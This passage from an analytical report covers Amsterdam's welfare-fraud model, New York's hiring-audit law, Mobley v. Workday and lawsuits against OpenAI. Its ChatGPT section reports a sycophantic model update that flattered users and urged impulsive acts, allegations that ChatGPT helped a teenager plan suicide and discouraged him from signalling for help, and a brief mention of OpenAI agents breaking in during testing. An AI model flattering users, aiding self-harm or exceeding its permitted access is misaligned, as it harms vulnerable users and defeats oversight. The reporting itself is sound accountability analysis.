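| Of those it flagged, what share had nothing to investigate? | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

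The model was harsher on Dutch applicants by the last measure and harsher on foreigners by the others. The results differ because investigators considered a smaller share of the Dutch applications worth investigating. The figures imply that the share was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for foreigners. When these rates differ, making the groups equal on one measure generally makes them unequal on another.

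The city chose to measure the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice is defensible, but political. A city that cared more about whether a flag meant the same thing for everybody would have chosen the last measure and started by correcting a bias against Dutch applicants.

#### The repair

The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones the model had flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely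 to wrongly flag women and Dutch people.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases not worth investigating, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western background and errors. In a new test, the model was about equally likely to wrongly flag Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's own tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

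The repair left the bias against men in place and made the model even more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, a group the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women.

#### The pilot

Between June and August 2023, the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. This time a flag could lead to an investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It led to more investigations than the old process and was barely better at finding the applications that warranted one.

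Some of this was easy to explain. The model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating, so its threshold was too low for ordinary applicants, but the city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found no equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

Chance may be part of the answer. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men. That is a gap of 22%, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.94 to 1.59, so the model might not have been biased against women. The real counts may differ, but a pilot of this size can easily miss a moderate bias or suggest one that isn't there. The accounts also conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. The joint investigation reports that they did, while Lighthouse's technical account describes the model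 as fully replacing them, which left the city unable to compare the two directly.

The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. His team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, told the council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop. He later said that a biased pilot would have been very hard to justify and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

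### Why one model stopped within months and the other ran for years

Smart Check was not clearly better engineered than the tax authority's model. Both learned from officials' past judgments, and both flagged some groups too often. But Amsterdam decided in advance what would count as failure, measured it on real applicants, and gave the results to someone who could end the project and would have to defend it in public. The tax authority mainly measured whether its model worked and how much money it brought in. It formally retired the model seven years after the deputy ombudsman's questions, while Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check about three months after the pilot ended.

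Amsterdam was also more open with outsiders than the tax authority, which had given its regulator false information. The city gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents when asked, and ran the newsroom's tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. The newsroom still had to trust the city to some extent, because the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

Amsterdam's officials had already seen a cabinet resign over a benefits algorithm, and Groot Wassink seems to have been thinking about how another scandal would look. If so, that resignation had some deterrent effect, even though the same prime minister and four parties soon returned to power.

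Stopping the model did not make the city's welfare checks fair, because the city went back to using caseworkers who, according to its own analysis, were biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the cancellation "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on the caseworkers' bias but has repeatedly postponed it.

### The people who had said no

A harder criticism is that Amsterdam should never have piloted the model. In autumn 2021 city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's objections led the city to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022, two months before the city first tested the model, the council went further and wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring every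 applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued for another 20 months.

De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. He may be right, but that does not make their objections wrong. They predicted discrimination, and the pilot gave the city no grounds to rule it out. They also raised objections that no pilot could answer. A test can show whether a model finds errors more fairly than a caseworker does, but not whether a city should score people for suspicion when they ask for help. De Zwart suggested building a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

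The city measured its caseworkers' bias during the project, and might not have done so otherwise. The measurements were useful because they showed which groups caseworkers wrongly flagged more often. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, was unimpressed by the finding of bias, since the council had always said that the existing system discriminated. The city could have measured this bias without building a model to replace its caseworkers.

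The elected city council could have settled the question of principle at the start, but it learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had first set for the pilot to begin. By then, Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its personal data commission had all approved the project. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said councillors were "being informed" and not asked to vote. The Participation Council, which represented the people the model would score, could only give advice.

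## Hiring software: New York's audit law and the case against Workday

Amsterdam chose to test its welfare model and stopped it when the results were poor. New York City requires bias tests for some hiring software, but its law does not require employers to act on the results and places no duty on the companies that make the software. A pending lawsuit in California, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns whether such a company can be liable for discrimination when its customers reject applicants.

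### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

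The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, but only if this output "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law exempts software that searches for people who have not yet applied.

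The employer must make sure the software is audited. The vendor, meaning the company that developed or sells the software, may arrange an audit for its customers but does not have to. The auditor must not have helped build or distribute the software, and must not work for or have a financial stake in the vendor or the employer. The city does not approve auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

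Before using the software, the employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice and explain how to ask for another selection process, although it doesn't have to offer one.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the audit law. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

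### The impact ratio

The central figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If an employer's software advances 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Such a ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove unlawful discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. The City of New York says in its published answers to employers' questions that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", though other laws against discrimination still apply.

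Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These are some of the combined groups in the city's own worked example:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Hispanic or Latino men | 205 | 90 | 43.9% | 0.841 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

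The last group's ratio is below 0.8, but it would have been 0.90 if the software had selected one more of these 17 women. The rules therefore let an auditor leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids false alarms, but it also removes any protection the audit might have given the smallest minorities. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, employers had omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

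For software that scores applicants without selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias among the highest scorers. Half of the men and half of the women might score above the median while men get nearly all of the top 5% of scores, and an employer with few vacancies may interview only the top 5%.

An audit can also combine data from different jobs and employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that this obscures the differences between positions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for driving jobs, and the software selects 60 of the men and 30 of the women. For office jobs, with the same number of applicants, it selects 30 men and 60 women. In each job, one sex is selected at half the rate of the other, a ratio of 0.5. But overall the software has selected 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the combined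 ratio is 1.0.

### Few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job applicant might. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers, mainly from those that had recently hired Cornell graduates and from leading providers of internships. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites.

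The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit. The sample leans towards graduate jobs, so the rate may differ for other jobs.

The study does not show that the other 95% were breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have been waiting for an auditor, and others may have published an audit where the students could not find it. When researchers followed up by email, 26 employers replied. Two supplied audits the students had missed, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

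Employers can decide for themselves whether the law applies, because the definition depends on how much weight they give the software. Suppose one employer bases 40% of its decision on the software's score, 30% on experience and 30% on a written test. The score is the heaviest criterion, so the law applies. A second employer uses the same software but gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each, so it needs no audit. An applicant sees the same form in both cases and cannot find out the weights. The law also provides no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion that it is exempt. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

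The weights are a poor measure of the software's influence, because professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment largely discounted the advice they received, yet it still changed whom they hired.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

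This behaviour makes financial sense. A bad audit could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the city's fines. An employer that concludes it is exempt avoids both. The law was supposed to reward fairer software by letting applicants compare employers, but the employers with the worst results have the most reason not to publish them.

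### The city barely checked

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read complaint records and made test calls to the city's 311 helpline. Three quarters of the calls about hiring software never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

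The auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the independence of a company's auditor and data quality. The department had not consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither check covered employers that had published nothing.

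The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first point carries little weight because callers could not get through and officials missed most of the potential problems in the documents they reviewed. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. *Null Compliance* had reported that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could act without a complaint.

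Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The extra staff could catch more missing or defective audits, but an employer that publishes a valid audit with an impact ratio of 0.6 would still comply with Local Law 144.

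### Can the vendor be the employer's agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Mobley alleges that it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him, according to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026). He claims that its recommendations have a disparate impact based on race, age and disability. New York's audits would not have tested for disparate impact based on age or disability.

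Workday was neither Mobley's employer nor a prospective one, so he needed another legal basis for suing it. He argued that it was either an employment agency or an agent acting on the employers' behalf. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the first theory because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she found the second plausible because Workday's customers might have delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants.

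A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The ruling therefore means that a software vendor can be liable as an agent if Mobley proves what he alleges. Lin did not find that Workday was an agent or that its software discriminated.

The theory has an obvious difficulty. If a manager uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by criteria the manager chose, nobody would call the spreadsheet's maker the employer's agent. The case for treating Workday differently is stronger if its software makes part of the judgment, for instance by deciding how well a person's experience fits a job. The court has yet to resolve the factual question of how much the software did this for any particular employer.

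### From one applicant to a nationwide case

On 16 May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that she found Mobley had sufficiently alleged a single policy affecting them all, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believed this was the first such certification in the US over age discrimination by hiring software.

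The decision was preliminary and required only modest evidence. It allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify potential members, who then had to opt in. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reported that the collective might include millions of people. More than 15,000 had joined by November 2026.

Workday kept trying to narrow the case. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held. The age claim was still pending that November. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June Lin refused to dismiss further claims against the company. The plaintiffs have also asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants over alleged race, sex, age and disability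 discrimination.

Workday responded with two filings on 10 November 2026, opposing the proposed classes and asking Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. The dispute concerns three features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two different companies built them and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

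Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features assessed the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective. Applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from the nearly 500 that had not.

The point about configuration is a serious objection to trying all the claims together, because software that was biased at one employer might have been harmless at another. The comparison of outcomes is a weaker argument. Most job applications fail whether or not software ranks them, so applicants would report many rejections and unanswered applications from both groups of employers even if the software had substantially reduced their chances. The court would need to compare how often applications failed in each group.

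### Who could see a pattern

Suppose hiring software cuts older applicants' chance of an interview from 5% to 3%, an impact ratio of 0.6. An older person who applies for 100 jobs would get three interviews on average instead of five. But about a quarter of people with a 5% chance would also get three or fewer, so this applicant can't tell whether the cause was bias or bad luck.

A single employer would also struggle to tell whether hiring software disadvantages older applicants. If it interviewed about six of 200 older applicants and 10 of 200 younger ones, the difference could easily be chance. Across 500 such employers, the totals would be about 3,000 and 5,000, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If the same feature disadvantages older people at many of them, Workday may be the only party able to notice.

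That assumes someone has recorded the applicants' ages. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the plaintiffs' evidence has a large gap, but the missing data doesn't show that the software is fair. New York requires employers to obtain audits for race and sex but not age, and it exempts the vendor. The EU's AI Act gives duties to both vendors and employers.

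Employers in New York can avoid an audit by saying that the software has too little influence on their decisions. In California, Workday argues in its defence that its customers make the decisions. Both claims may be true of a particular vacancy, but each places responsibility on a recruiter who probably sees only a ranked list and cannot tell whether the ranking is biased.

Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, the people who joined could still sue individually, but each would have to show that the software had affected their own applications.

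## ChatGPT and harm to users: release decisions before the courts

OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT when members of the public use it directly. It therefore has no customer to point to, as Workday can point to the employers who configured its software when someone accuses that software of bias. The user is usually the only person watching the conversation and may be a child or in a crisis, so much depends on what OpenAI checks before it releases a model.

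### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

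OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked helpful individually, had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

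Before the release, the results of automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests, which can block a release, mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users, though they also covered its answers about suicide and health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

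The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the training had gone wrong by giving people too much of what they liked. Like the backup computer on Ariane 5, the trial had the same flaw as the system it was supposed to protect.

Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and these testers' unease, and "decided to launch", which it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI's account names no individual, so readers cannot tell from it who made the decision or whether anyone argued against it.

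By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew there was a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to consider blocking a release over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and publish the known limitations of each update. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

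OpenAI explained itself within days, far sooner than the Dutch tax authority did, but it chose what to explain, and no forum in Bovens's sense could demand the rest. It took longer to extend its testing to more serious risks. In October 2025, after it had released GPT-5, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for future models. On a deliberately difficult test of more than 1,000 mental health conversations, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time, and the October version 92%.

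### A million people a week

Those test results come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also estimates how many users show signs of distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny percentage is many people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
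| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially. Rare events are hard to count because false alarms can outnumber real cases, even when a detector catches most of the real ones. Suppose that 0.05% of users, or 400,000 people, are planning suicide, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag nearly 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people. A detector could also miss people who never state their plans openly.

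The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Some of these people would have been in the same state without it, and may have turned to it for that reason. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use it, or with users of a different version. OpenAI is better placed than anyone to compare versions, but it would find it hard to justify leaving suicidal users with one it believed was worse.

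OpenAI estimated that its latest changes had cut unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in ordinary use, but it did not publish the starting rate. If 10% of responses had been unsatisfactory before the changes, 3.5% still were, which would be 42,000 a week if each of the 1.2 million people received one response. A starting rate of 1% would leave 4,200 a week. The clinicians who rated the responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as unsatisfactory is also somewhat uncertain.

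### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate case, repeats many of their allegations. It alleges that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death, wrote a note for him and advised him on hiding an injury. It also alleges that when he wanted to leave a sign that someone might find in time to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to.

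The parents also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet nothing ended the conversations. If they can prove this, their evidence will resemble the evidence about Tesla's strikeouts, because it will show that OpenAI's own system repeatedly detected the danger.

#### Shortened testing and weaker rules

The parents blame two sets of decisions. The first concerns the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI learned of a coming Google release, moved its own launch to the day before, and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. Altman allegedly overruled staff who asked for more time. Florida quotes an employee saying that OpenAI had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

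These claims rest largely on press interviews, and even if true, they don't establish that the short testing period contributed to Adam's death. The team that was reportedly rushed assesses catastrophic risks, and more weeks of that work might have revealed nothing about how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager over several months. To link the short testing period to his death, Adam's parents would need to show that OpenAI skipped a test that would probably have exposed the problem.

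The second set of decisions concerns the rules OpenAI wrote for its models. In an amended complaint in October 2025, the parents alleged that the rules originally required the models to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI changed the rules to require the models to stay in the conversation, and in February 2025 it moved suicide from a list of prohibited content to a list of subjects that require care. Adam's use allegedly grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 in April.

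The change in the rules is partly defensible, because a person who confides in a chatbot may have told nobody else, and a flat refusal could leave them more isolated. The more serious allegation is that ChatGPT continued the conversation and then helped with the plan, which even the newer rules did not permit.

#### Safeguards in long conversations

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* and acknowledged in it that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline at first but, after many messages, give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said it had sometimes failed to block content because its classifier, a program that rates how dangerous a message is, had underestimated the danger.

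Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply has an independent chance *q* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is one in 1,000, the chance over 300 replies is about 26%. The same model would score 99.9% on a test that uses single questions.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. It had also begun to send some sensitive conversations to models that apply its safety rules more consistently, a step it had announced in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In a later post about recognising context, OpenAI still called detecting a risk that only becomes clear over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

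#### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product. Under OpenAI's terms, users under 18 needed a parent's permission, users could not use ChatGPT for self-harm or try to get around its safeguards, and they relied on its answers at their own risk.

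The argument about cause is serious, because someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts might have died without using a chatbot. But a jury could find, as in the Tesla case, that the product was one of several causes. The 100 referrals only partly help OpenAI, because they show both that a safeguard worked many times and that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

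The terms of use are a weaker defence. OpenAI did not verify users' ages, and someone at risk of self-harm may be too ill to comply with a ban on using ChatGPT for that purpose. Product liability law generally covers foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI evidently expected users to raise the subject of suicide, since it was already testing its models' answers about it.

The sycophantic update can't have contributed to Adam's death, because OpenAI released it 13 days after he died. Florida obscures this by quoting OpenAI's apology for the update when it describes the model Adam used. OpenAI's remark that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while may help the parents more, because it suggests that earlier versions had the same tendency.

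### Florida's ten counts

Florida sued on 1 June 2026. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, said it was the first state to sue OpenAI, as Fischer reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. The Florida Attorney General's office made ten claims:

| Count | Claim | What Florida alleges, in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practices | ChatGPT does substantial harm that users cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh |
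| 2 | Unconscionable practices | OpenAI imposed one-sided terms that users could not negotiate or properly understand |
| 3 | Deceptive practices | Claims about safety and reliability were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer |
| 4 | Children's data | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent |
| 5 | Negligence | The defendants did not take reasonable care in design, testing and warnings |
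| 6 | Gross negligence | They consciously disregarded people's safety |
| 7 | Defective design (strict liability) | ChatGPT was less safe than consumers expect, its risks outweighed its benefits, or a safer design was available |
| 8 | Failure to warn (strict liability) | They gave no adequate warning of known dangers |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI said ChatGPT was safe for teenagers when it knew, or should have known, that it was not |
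| 10 | Public nuisance | ChatGPT damages public health |

The first four counts rely on Florida's consumer protection law, under which the state has less to prove than the Raines do. For a deceptive practice, it has to show that a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that person's detriment. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Florida quotes a social media post that says ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and points out that OpenAI introduced parental controls only in September 2025 and that they work only if the family links a child's account to a parent's. The safety claim is specific enough for a court to test, while Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts "in your pocket" is closer to an ordinary boast.

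Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under this law, a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state alleges that tens of thousands of its residents under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court found one wilful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty for OpenAI would be $200 million. The children would not necessarily receive any of that money.

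Altman is a defendant on every count except the ninth. Florida alleges that he personally approved ChatGPT's features and pushed GPT-4o out without enough safety review. No executive faced a comparable claim over the Tempe crash. The personal claims could force an answer about who made the release decision, which OpenAI left open in its account of the April update. Florida will need better evidence than the complaint offers, since much of its case against Altman comes from a magazine article and some of it concerns his conduct at earlier companies.

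Some of the evidence is also weaker than Florida suggests. Florida cites a study in which members of the public who used AI were misdiagnosed as often as people diagnosing themselves. That would mean AI did not help them, not that it made things worse. In another study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, but lonely people may use it more. Several other studies tested a range of chatbots, so their results may not apply to ChatGPT.

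The case was in federal court for part of the summer before a judge returned it to state court, as Dickerson reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). On 28 September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Uthmeier's office had earlier widened its investigation of OpenAI to consider possible criminal charges, as Rohrer noted in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026).

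### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, though this demand has little to do with the consumer harm the suits describe.

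According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), all of the eight states suing OpenAI except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and the group is much smaller than the 42 that took on Meta in 2023. Other states may follow, since Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a coalition was investigating the company. California sued in November, but over a break-in by OpenAI's agents during testing. The Meta litigation gives the states some reason for optimism. Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children, as Levy reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

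OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system could be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. It said it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". According to OpenAI figures cited by Levy, nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and on average they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it. The lawsuits are mostly about the few who use it for hours, and the average is little guide to their use.

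Private plaintiffs had already filed dozens of cases when the eight states sued. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Are a chatbot's words a product?

Strict liability for a defective design applies to products, and Florida simply asserts that ChatGPT is one. American courts have been reluctant to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It feared that publishers would otherwise hold back useful information. But it accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, because pilots use them as technical tools. ChatGPT has something in common with both books and charts. Unlike a book, it writes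 a new answer for each reader, so OpenAI can't check the text before publication, though it can monitor the conversation as it happens.

If ChatGPT's answers are protected speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, a court may not be able to punish OpenAI for their content.

The most important ruling so far came in a case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the claims proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed product liability claims over defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

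No appeals court reviewed that ruling. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. The families could receive money, as Elaine Herzberg's family did from Uber, but no jury would hear how Character.AI had tested its chatbots. Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described the complaint as a template for other states.

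Conway's distinction seems to work for some features. Leaving out an age check or parental alert is a choice about how the app works, and a court could order OpenAI to add one without judging anything ChatGPT wrote. Sycophancy is harder to classify because OpenAI produced it through a choice of reward signals, which looks like a design decision, but users experience it entirely as words.

The same dispute has arisen over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two people died. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

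### Other people's choices and other people's benefits

Courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, and so not legally caused by anyone else. They make exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to protect that person. The argument from free choice is weaker for a 16-year-old than for an adult, and weaker still if the product helped to shape the choice. In a shooting, the gunman's decision is an obvious cause, but his victims were bystanders, like those in the Tesla case. They had no part in his decision and had not agreed to any terms of use.

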